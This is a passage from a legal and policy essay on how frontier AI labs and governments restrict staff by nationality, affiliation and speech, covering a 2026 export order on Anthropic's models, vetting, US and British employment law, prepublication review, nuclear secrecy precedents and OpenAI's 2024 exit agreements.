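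The nuclear power industry, Nevo's precedent for vetting AI staff, has faced this problem for decades. Its companies share information about workers they have refused unescorted access. But the federal vetting rules require each company to tell such a worker why she was refused, let her submit further information, and have someone who took no part in the decision review the decision. AI labs that voluntarily adopted a shared standard could copy the vetting without the review.

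## Can staff be restricted for where they come from, whom they know or what they join?

A rule based on citizenship or membership allows an employer to keep an employee from her work without alleging anything about her, whereas vetting at least examines her individually. In June 2026 the US government imposed such a rule on Anthropic.

### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that it would need a licence to transfer either model to any other country or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). US export law defines a foreign person as someone who is not a citizen, a permanent resident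 or a protected person such as a refugee. The order therefore covered an Anthropic engineer in San Francisco on a work visa as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer because it couldn't screen users by nationality at short notice.

The order was prompted by concern about Fable 5's safeguards, not about Anthropic's staff. Amazon had told officials about a way to get around the safeguards, and the administration thought Anthropic hadn't taken the problem seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Nobody alleged that a foreign employee had leaked anything. The order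 was also badly designed for catching spies, because it let a Chinese citizen with permanent residence keep using the models but barred a Canadian on a work visa.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and gave the same permission to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the terms. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, including for transfers to foreign persons inside the United States, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Anthropic's foreign staff had lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for eighteen days.

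Lutnick's power to do this is doubtful. He relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies three times since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but Lutnick withdrew the controls before a court ruled on them.

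Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). An engineer who lost access had nothing to appeal, because no official had made a decision about her.

### Deemed exports and technology control plans

Export law applies to employees through the deemed-export rule. The rule treats a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as having exported it to her country of nationality. If a chipmaker needs a licence to email a design to India, it also needs one to show the design to an Indian engineer in San Jose. The rule doesn't cover published information or most university research meant for publication.

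AI complicates this because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored. In their Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel give the example of an employee who tests whether an unreleased model will help with chemical or biological weapons. If the model answers well, it may have released controlled technical data to her. A lab could therefore break export law by having a foreign employee do ordinary safety work, even if the government never controls the model itself.

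Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used technology control plans for decades to comply with the deemed-export rule. These written procedures set out who may see controlled technology and how to keep it from everyone else. The Commerce Department looks for six elements: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel want frontier labs to adopt such plans and also log employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs.

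Those logs would record an engineer's thinking in detail, including her mistakes and half-formed ideas. If a lab logged only the foreign staff who ran weapons tests, rather than everyone who ran them, those staff would have much less privacy than colleagues doing the same job.

Some foreign staff will still need a licence. Each application covers one person and includes their CV, and the lab must keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions cover nationals of partner countries but not Chinese nationals. Under the separate arms-export rules, the government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for weapons-related technical data. Khawam and Schnabel therefore accept that labs may have to exclude Chinese nationals from tests designed to draw out such data.

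### How many people would a nationality rule affect?

The most widely used estimate, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it overstates how many are foreign persons. In a newer count, which Khawam and Schnabel cite, the think tank MacroPolo found that 38 per cent of researchers publishing at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Many of them work outside the United States.

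No lab has published figures on the nationalities of its staff. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports only that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals. In April 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley asked nine AI companies how many Chinese nationals they employed, how many of those could reach model weights, and which roles the companies closed to them. The senators requested answers by 26 May in a letter printed in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Banks, 2026).

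### The case for excluding Chinese nationals

Supporters of exclusion argue mainly that staff can be coerced. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to help the intelligence services, and Lyons told the Senate that people who refuse face imprisonment. The state can also threaten relatives or stop them leaving the country. An engineer with a spotless record and no wish to spy may then have to choose between her employer and her parents, and a screening questionnaire could not have predicted her choice.

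Ten Republican senators used this argument in a letter about the Energy Department's national laboratories, The Washington Times (2026) reported in January. About 3,200 Chinese nationals had received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in the 2024 fiscal year. According to Senator James Lankford's *Lankford, Cotton, and Colleagues Urge Department of Energy to Ban Chinese Nationals*, the senators gave three reasons why vetting wasn't enough: the department had too few staff to do it, China hides people's links to the Communist Party, and even someone without such links could be forced to hand over what they had learned. Paul Dabbar, a former Energy Department official, had proposed a somewhat softer rule to a Senate committee, a default ban with waivers the department could grant (South China Morning Post). These proposals concern government laboratories, but it is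 hard to see why the third reason wouldn't also apply to private ones.

The factual claim about AI labs is harder to check. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) concluded from anonymous interviews with more than 100 specialists that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every US frontier lab, and that a large fraction of the labs' researchers were Chinese nationals. They published no count of spies or staff. They also wrote that China uses people with family or financial ties to the mainland as sources, including US citizens. If so, a ban on Chinese nationals would miss many of the people China could pressure.

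The base-rate arithmetic applies to nationality bans as much as to polygraphs. If the invented lab with 2,000 staff and two spies employs 400 Chinese nationals, including both spies, a ban on Chinese nationals would remove both spies and 398 loyal employees, or 199 for each spy. That is a better ratio than many screening tests achieve, but only because the example assumes that both spies are Chinese nationals. The engineer whom prosecutors accuse of bugging OpenAI's conference room, for example, is a Saudi citizen.

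Exclusion meant to keep people from helping China may also drive them to work there. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home (Fortune (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists made a related argument about research grants, saying that a scientist whom the government rejects over her affiliations keeps her idea and has a new reason to look for money elsewhere. The evidence for an exodus from AI is mixed. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 still did. There was considerable official suspicion in those six years, so people in this field may be harder to drive away than Marcus expects, although there was no ban during that time.

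### Contacts and conduct instead of nationality

Khawam and Schnabel would base restrictions on a person's contacts and conduct. Their model is an arms-export rule for foreign companies that handle American defence technology. Under that rule, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee. The company instead relies on a government clearance or checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing ties to their agents or nationals, and business or financial interests.

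One proposal would match the depth of a background check to the harm an employee could do. Most staff would be checked only for immigration status and against government watchlists. People who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would answer a detailed questionnaire and accept continuous vetting. This is considerably narrower than the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which called for a clearance-style form from everyone.

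A contacts test still isn't neutral about where staff come from. An engineer from Chengdu who phones her mother every Sunday has continuing contact with a Chinese national, while an engineer from Toronto can phone her mother just as often without having any. The test is fairer than a ban because the engineer from Chengdu can explain the calls and an investigator can distinguish a mother from a recruiter. How much fairer it is depends on whether anyone considers her explanation, which a private lab has no duty to do.

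Lyons proposes a more precise rule in his testimony. He wants Congress to let the executive designate particular recruitment programmes and front organisations, and to make it a crime to knowingly accept money or other material benefits from them. The offence would target the payment, "not association, not membership, not speech". A person under pressure from Beijing could report it and receive protection. This proposal would harm employees' freedom less than the foreign-influence checks he also proposes across the technology sector, because it would punish a specific act that a prosecutor would have to prove.

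### What happened under the China Initiative

The United States recently looked for spies among scientists with ties to China. In November 2018 the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft. It caught some spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese grants or posts, charges that didn't require proof of theft.

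In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* published an analysis of 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and courts had convicted about a quarter of the defendants. The low conviction rate partly reflects pending cases and defendants who were out of reach in China.

Two prosecutions show how suspicion went beyond the evidence. Anming Hu, a Canadian citizen born in China, taught engineering at the University of Tennessee. FBI agents followed him and his son for nearly two years without finding that he had spied, and prosecutors then charged him with hiding his ties to a Beijing university from NASA. At his 2021 trial, an agent admitted that he had used false information about Hu. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and the judge acquitted him. The university had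 already dismissed him but later gave him his job back. Prosecutors also charged Gang Chen, an MIT professor and US citizen, with failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. They dropped the case a year later, after the Energy Department told them he had not been required to disclose those affiliations.

The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said that his review hadn't found prosecutors acting out of bias, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful perception.

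Yu Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 US-based scientists of Chinese descent, and 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers. Those who answered may have been more worried than those who didn't, and the pandemic and anti-Asian violence occurred in the same years. But the researchers also traced where scientists worked through publication records, and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75 per cent after the Initiative began. About two-thirds of those who left went to China.

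Investigators who start with a person's nationality and then look for an offence will usually find an undeclared grant or a forgotten visiting post, because these are common in scientists' careers. A lab that used long disclosure forms and checked them mostly for Chinese names would produce cases like Chen's even with no prosecutor involved.

### What US law forbids, and its security exceptions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers with at least 15 staff from discriminating by race or national origin. National origin means where a person or her ancestors came from, so a lab may not treat an American citizen as a greater risk because she was born in Shanghai. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), however, the Supreme Court held that Title VII does not forbid a company to hire only US citizens, unless the policy has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national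 origin. A lab that refused Chinese nationals while hiring British and Indian ones would find it hard to argue that its policy was based only on citizenship.

The Immigration and Nationality Act fills part of this gap by generally barring employers from discriminating by citizenship or immigration status when hiring or firing, but it protects only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most recent permanent residents. Engineers on temporary work visas, whom the deemed-export rule affects most, are not protected. Some federal courts have let such noncitizens sue private employers under an 1866 civil rights law, but courts disagree about whether it applies.

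Both modern laws have national security exceptions. Title VII doesn't apply when a person hasn't met a security requirement imposed on the job under a federal programme based on a statute or executive order. The immigration law allows discrimination by citizenship where another law, an executive order or a government contract requires it. Anthropic could cut off its foreign staff in June without breaking the immigration law because the Commerce Department had ordered it to. A lab that imposed the same restriction on its own initiative wouldn't have that defence. A private vetting scheme isn't a federal security programme, and a voluntary partnership under NSPM-11 may not be one either, since the memorandum sets no requirements for any job.

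Companies have already misread export law in this way. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found it had demanded extra documents from permanent residents for export compliance, although export law treats them like citizens. The same year, the department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people granted asylum on similar grounds, but it dropped the case in 2025. Banks and Grassley's question about closed roles is awkward for a lab to answer, because a list of jobs that Chinese nationals may not hold could become evidence against the company unless the law requires the restriction.

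British law protects foreign staff more directly. The Equality Act 2010 counts nationality as part of race, so a lab in London generally can't exclude people for being Chinese citizens. The act has an exception for national security, but the employer must show that the measure was proportionate, and a ban that included canteen staff would not be.

### A shipyard worker's party membership: *United States v. Robel*

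The leading American case on restricting workers for what they join involved Eugene Robel, a machinist at the Todd Shipyards in Seattle and a member of the Communist Party. He had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership. The Subversive Activities Control Act of 1950 made it a crime for members of a communist organisation to work in any "defense facility" if the organisation was under a final order to register with the government. In 1962 the Secretary of Defense added the shipyard to the list of such facilities. Robel stayed in his job, and a grand jury indicted him the next year. He faced up to five years in prison.

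In *United States v. Robel* (1967) the Supreme Court struck down this part of the act by six votes to two. Chief Justice Warren accepted that Congress could protect defence plants from sabotage and keep people who would commit it out of sensitive posts. He objected that the act did not distinguish passive members from active ones, people who rejected the party's unlawful aims from those who shared them, or trivial jobs from sensitive ones. The government had inferred that Robel was dangerous from his membership alone, which Warren called guilt by association. He also noted that Robel went straight back to work at the shipyard after his arrest, which suggested that officials weren't very worried about him.

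Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the Court was risking other people's safety. He argued that officials might not learn which party member would obey an order to sabotage a ship until the ship had sunk, and that Robel could have chosen between his job and his party membership. White's objection is a serious one for an AI lab, where a single theft of model weights can't be undone. It is a weaker argument for banning every member from every job, since most jobs give nobody the chance to do that kind of damage.

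### An engineer who wants her own industry to stop

Suppose an engineer at a frontier lab has access to model weights and belongs to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. She attends its meetings and, on a Saturday, marches outside her own office.

If Congress barred members of groups like PauseAI from working at frontier labs, courts would almost certainly strike down the law under *Robel*. The challenge would be easier than Robel's own, because the government had found that his party was under Soviet control, whereas PauseAI seeks to change the law by legal means.

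A narrower rule might survive. Officials could ask someone who wanted unescorted access to weights whether she would damage or release a model to stop its development, and refuse her if they had evidence that she would. The question has some basis, because a person who thinks her employer may kill everyone has a possible motive for sabotage. Some campaigners also break the law. Members of Stop AI, a separate group, have blockaded OpenAI's entrances, and in November 2025 the company locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from someone formerly associated with the group. Those facts would justify asking what a particular employee has done or plans to do, but they are very weak evidence about a person who signs petitions.

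A rule that two people must approve any operation on the weights protects them whatever she believes, and her employer doesn't have to ask.

If the lab dismissed her without any government involvement, she couldn't rely on *Robel*, because the First Amendment doesn't bind private companies. California's Labor Code would help her, though. Sections 1101 and 1102 forbid employers to control their employees' political activities or affiliations, or to influence them by threatening dismissal, and the state's supreme court held in 1979 that political activity includes campaigning for a cause. The lab would probably answer that it had acted on a security risk and not on her politics. A court would then have to decide whether that was true, and a file full of notes about marches would count against the lab. Many other states offer private employees no comparable protection.

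In Britain, an employee dismissed over her political opinions or affiliation can claim unfair dismissal from her first day. This wasn't so in 2004, when Serco, a British contractor, dismissed the bus driver Arthur Redfearn after voters elected him as a councillor for the far-right British National Party. He hadn't worked there long enough to claim unfair dismissal. In *Redfearn v. United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled by four votes to three that the law had failed to protect his freedom of association. Parliament then removed the qualifying period for such dismissals. The employer can still argue before a tribunal that the dismissal was fair.

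### Can lab staff organise?

American law gives employees their broadest protection when they act together. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects private-sector employees who form unions, bargain or take other joint action for "mutual aid or protection". Employees without a union are also protected. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protected seven machinists who had walked out of a bitterly cold workshop in Baltimore, even though they had broken a company rule against leaving without permission.

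Several engineers who jointly object to a clearance-style questionnaire would have a good claim under the same section, because vetting that can lead to their dismissal is a working condition. A lab with a recognised union would probably have to bargain before introducing such vetting. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled in 1989 that employers must bargain over drug tests for current staff, and in 1997 over hidden cameras. A union could use that right to demand written criteria, an appeal and limits on what the insider-threat team may read.

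The act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others, and managers who shape company policy. A research engineer with no staff is covered, but her team leader may not be, nor may a senior safety researcher who helps decide whether to release a model. These exclusions matter at a lab because the people in such roles often have the best evidence of danger and the most standing to object.

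Section 7 is also limited by subject matter. It protects joint action about employees' own interests at work, including appeals to the press and to legislators. A letter asking a lab not to sell its models to the military, or to stop building them, mainly concerns the product and the public. Protection weakens as a campaign moves further from the signatories' own working lives. The Right to Warn letter of 2024 has a stronger claim to protection than most letters about weapons, because in it lab staff asked not to face retaliation for raising concerns.

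### When security officials chose the union

Officials have overridden these rights before. In September 1948 the Atomic Energy Commission directed General Electric to stop recognising the United Electrical Workers at the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory, which the company ran for the government in Schenectady, New York. The union's national officers had refused to sign affidavits that they weren't communists. The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 didn't make refusing a crime. A union whose officers refused lost the help of the National Labor Relations Board, but employers could still deal with it.

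The AEC objected to the officers' loyalties, not to anything the laboratory's workers had done. It had reason to worry about who would hold influence inside a secret reactor laboratory, and a strike there could have delayed military work. But it already investigated each worker, and people it trusted with atomic secrets lost their chosen representatives because of what others believed. The AEC used its position as the customer to impose the order, as the Navy did in its decision about Greene a few years later. A frontier lab that depends on Pentagon contracts would be open to the same pressure.

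*Robel* would give workers a better argument against such an order today, but the government still holds that bargaining can endanger security. In March 2025 President Trump ended collective bargaining at many federal agencies on national-security grounds. The power he used covers federal employees but not private contractors.

### Letters, unions and campaigns

Staff at AI companies have organised mostly around what their employers build. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Google staff launched the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, which has no general right to bargain for the company's employees. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London had sought to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google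 had dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

How employees fare when they challenge their employer depends heavily on how sought-after they are. Some researchers at the leading labs criticise their employers' decisions in public, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). Less sought-after employees have fared worse. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said all of them had disrupted its offices, while the organisers said some had only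 watched.

Campaigning can also be patient, technical work. A former Google DeepMind employee published *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, a draft policy that would rule out targeting without human control and mass profiling of people who aren't under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff would review contracts. The panel couldn't block a contract, but AI employees would learn each year how often the company's leaders had overruled it. The author sent earlier versions to subject-matter experts for comment. That is a sensible way to write a policy, but a security regime can make such contact awkward.

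### How reporting duties could reach a campaign

The SL5 draft would require staff at SenL-3 and above to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Both requirements could easily apply to union and political activity, though neither mentions it. PauseAI has chapters in several countries, so an engineer who helps run its American branch will have regular foreign contacts. So will an engineer who asks a British union how DeepMind's staff organised. An unpaid seat on a campaign's committee might count as a second job, depending on how the lab defines one.

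The government's criteria show how wide such a definition can be. SEAD 4's guideline on outside activities covers paid or volunteer service to any organisation, domestic or foreign, that analyses, discusses or publishes material on defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. The concern is legitimate, because a consultant to a defence think tank may disclose secrets while trying to help. But read literally, the guideline covers work for nearly every group that campaigns about advanced AI. If a lab copied it, an employee might have to tell her security team that she volunteered for an organisation that wanted the lab closed.

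US labour law would prohibit some of these restrictions. Employers may not spy on union activity, and the National Labor Relations Board has long treated coercive questions about it as unlawful. In *Stericycle* (2023), the Board also held that a workplace rule is presumptively unlawful if an employee could reasonably read it as discouraging joint action, unless the employer shows that a narrower rule wouldn't meet its needs. A lab could defend a duty to report approaches from foreign officials or offers of foreign money, but would have much more trouble defending a duty to report every conversation with a foreign colleague about pay or vetting. These protections don't cover supervisors and managers, and might not cover campaigns about the technology itself.

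A lab that collects reports of foreign contacts to find spies will also end up with a partial list of its organisers, and the team that holds the list may later have to decide which staff look disgruntled.

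## What may current and former staff say in public?

Four legal limits may apply when an engineer in a union or campaign speaks publicly about her lab: trade-secret law, a nondisclosure agreement, a non-disparagement agreement and government classification. They cover different things, so a remark may breach one without breaching the others.

| Limit | What it covers | How long it lasts | What a breach can cost |
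|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that the company takes reasonable care to protect | As long as the information stays secret | Damages or a court order; up to 10 years in prison for theft, or 15 if the thief intends to benefit a foreign government |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Whatever the contract defines as confidential | As the contract states, sometimes indefinitely | Dismissal, damages or a court order |
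| Non-disparagement agreement | Criticism, even if it is true and reveals nothing | As the contract states, sometimes for life | Damages, or loss of severance pay or shares |
| Classification | Information under government control that an official has judged would harm national security if released | Until the government declassifies it | Loss of clearance, loss of earnings from a book, or prison |

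Trade-secret law applies whether or not an employee has signed anything. It protects a training method that competitors would pay for, but not the fact that her colleagues think the chief executive ignores them. A nondisclosure agreement can cover both, because the company writes the definition of confidential information. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for an alleged leak. By his own account, he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document on safety after removing anything sensitive. When he asked what in it was confidential, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

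A non-disparagement agreement can prohibit criticism that reveals no secrets. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Whistleblower Network News, gave the example of a former OpenAI employee who tells a friend that the company's latest public research paper is poor. That remark could have breached the agreement OpenAI then used. Such clauses are hard to defend on security grounds, since criticizing a published paper gives a foreign spy no useful information.

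Officials can classify information only if the government owns, produced or controls it. A lab's own research doesn't normally qualify, so most staff will come across classified information only through government contracts.

An engineer has less freedom to speak publicly while she works at the lab than after she leaves. The lab can usually dismiss her for an interview that breaches none of the four limits, unless a statute protects what she said. Once she leaves, the lab can no longer threaten her job, but her contracts may still bind her. Some statutes let her report to the authorities despite those contracts, but few protect her if she speaks to a journalist.

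### When the government must approve a manuscript

Prepublication review is the duty to submit writing to a government agency for approval before publishing it. People who get access to the most sensitive intelligence sign an agreement accepting this duty, which generally lasts for life. It can already apply to lab staff. An engineer who gets such access to install a model on an intelligence agency's network may still have to submit her writing about that work to the government decades later.

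The courts first upheld the practice in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti had left the CIA in 1969 and was planning a book about it. The agency obtained an order requiring him to submit his writing for review before publishing it. A federal appeals court upheld the order for classified information, but held that the First Amendment protected his right to publish anything unclassified or already officially disclosed. It also required the CIA to respond to submissions within 30 days. The agency demanded 339 cuts, then reduced them to 168. His publisher released the book in 1974 with blank spaces where the deleted passages had been.

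Frank Snepp, a CIA officer who had served in Saigon, didn't submit his book for review. *Decent Interval* (1977) criticised the agency for abandoning Vietnamese who had worked for it. The government did not allege that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court ruled six to three, without hearing oral argument, that he must hand over all his profits. The majority reasoned that, whatever the book contained, he had broken a promise the CIA relied on. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Snepp's earnings didn't come from secrets, so the government had no claim to them.

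The government defends review by arguing that an author can't always tell which details are dangerous. A harmless-looking date may identify an informant when combined with another document, and nobody can withdraw a fact once it is in print. The majority in *Snepp* also accepted that foreign intelligence services share less with an agency that can't control its former staff. These are good reasons to let an official read a manuscript, but they don't explain why an author should lose everything she earned from a book that revealed no secrets.

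Critics object mainly to how long review takes and how unclear its rules are. Five former officials and military personnel challenged the system in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021). One of them, Mark Fallon, a former counterterrorism investigator, had written a book on the abuse of prisoners. Its review took more than seven months and ended with 113 redactions. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited about eleven months, although the court in *Marchetti* had set a limit of 30 days. The plaintiffs argued that the standards for what authors must submit and what reviewers could remove were vague, and that authors therefore censored themselves. The appeals court held that *Snepp* controlled the case and that the agencies' review systems were reasonable. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2022.

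The dispute over John Bolton's memoir shows how prepublication review can become political. Bolton had been President Trump's national security adviser. In April 2020 the career official reviewing his manuscript concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then started a second review, and the government sued to stop publication. A judge refused to block the book because booksellers already had copies, although he thought Bolton had probably endangered national security. The Justice Department dropped the case a year later.

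Labs run private versions of this system. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on papers it considered strategically important for generative AI, and required researchers to persuade more colleagues before publishing. A company may reasonably keep a profitable technique secret. But its reviewers can also block a paper because it makes a product look bad, and the researcher has no constitutional claim against them.

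### Knowledge that is secret from the start

Information ordinarily becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, requires no such decision for nuclear data. Under the Act, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, or their use to generate energy is Restricted Data unless the government has declassified it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a new bomb design alone at home has created a secret that she may not share. Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will harm the United States carries up to ten years in prison, and disclosing it with intent to harm the country can carry a life sentence.

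The government tried to enforce this rule against the press in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department argued that the result was Restricted Data even if every piece was public. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in March. He accepted that a mistaken ban would damage free speech, but reasoned that mistakenly allowing publication could help cause a nuclear war.

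The ban lasted about six months. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. No appeals court decided whether the government may treat knowledge created by private citizens as secret from the start.

The rule could already apply inside a frontier lab. Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to test whether its models reveal information about nuclear weapons. If a model combined public physics into a workable weapon design, its answer could be Restricted Data even though no official wrote it. The engineer who asked the question then couldn't publish the answer, even to prove that the model was dangerous.

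Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government may also order a patent applicant to keep an invention secret, even if the government had no part in the work, and may renew the order every year. A lab can mostly avoid this risk by not seeking patents on its techniques, although its researchers would then have less to publish.

### What a similar rule for AI would do

A rule that made advanced AI research secret from the start would affect papers most directly. A researcher would need to know before publishing whether the rule covered her method. Defining what it covered would be harder than for atomic weapons, because a technique that makes a dangerous model more capable may also improve translation software, while bomb designs have few civilian uses. The rule could stop a researcher from explaining how to remove a model's safeguards, but it could also stop outside scientists from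 checking a lab's claim that the safeguards work.

In August 1982, the Defense Department had about 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego just before it opened, because it feared that Soviet scientists would benefit. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (1985) later made it policy to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted wherever possible, and to use classification where national security required control. An AI version of the Restricted Data rule would instead make restriction the default.

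Changing jobs would become harder too. Federal trade-secret law doesn't let a court stop someone from taking a job merely because of what she knows. But if her knowledge were a government secret, she could commit a crime by explaining it to colleagues at a new lab who weren't approved to hear it. She could work only for employers with approved staff. This would have much the same effect as a noncompete agreement, even in California, where such agreements are generally void.

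Congress does not appear to be considering an equivalent of Restricted Data for AI research, and NSPM-11 does not contain one. The investor Marc Andreessen said in December 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify AI mathematics, as the government had once classified areas of physics, but no public proposal followed. Aschenbrenner's plan for government-run AI development would produce similar secrecy by requiring researchers to hold clearances.

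### Leo Szilárd's petition

The scientists who built the atomic bomb could object to its use only in secret. Leo Szilárd, a physicist at the project's Chicago laboratory who had helped persuade the US government to begin the work, drafted a petition to President Truman. By 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, 70 people had signed it, including Szilárd. They asked Truman not to use the bomb against Japan unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

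They sent the petition through the official channel. Szilárd gave it to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, and Compton sent it to the Army. General Leslie Groves, the project's director, held it until 1 August, then sent it to the office of Secretary of War Henry Stimson. The order to use the bomb had gone out on 25 July, and an American crew dropped it on Hiroshima on 6 August. Truman almost certainly never saw the petition. When Szilárd tried to publish it later that month, Army officials told him it was secret, and the public did not see it for more than a decade.

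Publishing the petition in July would have revealed the country's most important military secret, so the signatories had no acceptable way to go public. There is also little reason to think Truman would have changed his mind. But after Hiroshima the bomb's existence was no longer a secret, and the petition contained no technical instructions. From then on, keeping it from the public mainly hid that scientists on the project had objected. The signatories had also depended on Groves to deliver the petition, although he wanted to use the bomb.

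### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

In May 2024, Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Her report, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, added that even acknowledging the agreement's existence was a breach. People who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which for many was worth millions of dollars.

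The papers gave employees 60 days to sign a release or lose the equity, but in at least two cases OpenAI set a deadline of seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, and the company replied that not signing "could impact your equity". California law requires employers to give departing staff at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, so OpenAI's deadline was close to the legal minimum. After one employee declined to sign and sought legal advice, OpenAI warned him that he would be unable to take part in future share sales. Because OpenAI was a private company, its staff could seldom sell shares outside the sales it organised, so he could have kept his shares but been unable to sell them.

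Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. He had joined in 2022 as a governance researcher and resigned in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. According to TIME, he stood to lose about $2 million, around 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He remained under a confidentiality agreement, so he could criticise the company but not reveal its secrets.

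Piper's report caused an outcry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published documents that made it hard to believe he hadn't known. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 for the company that held the equity, and they contained several ways to cancel or freeze it. His signature doesn't prove what he knew, because he could have signed the papers without reading them closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, one of twelve former employees who sought to support Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, later declared to the court that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

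On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested shares, whether or not they had signed the exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released most people from earlier ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) noted an exception for agreements in which each side had promised not to criticise the other.

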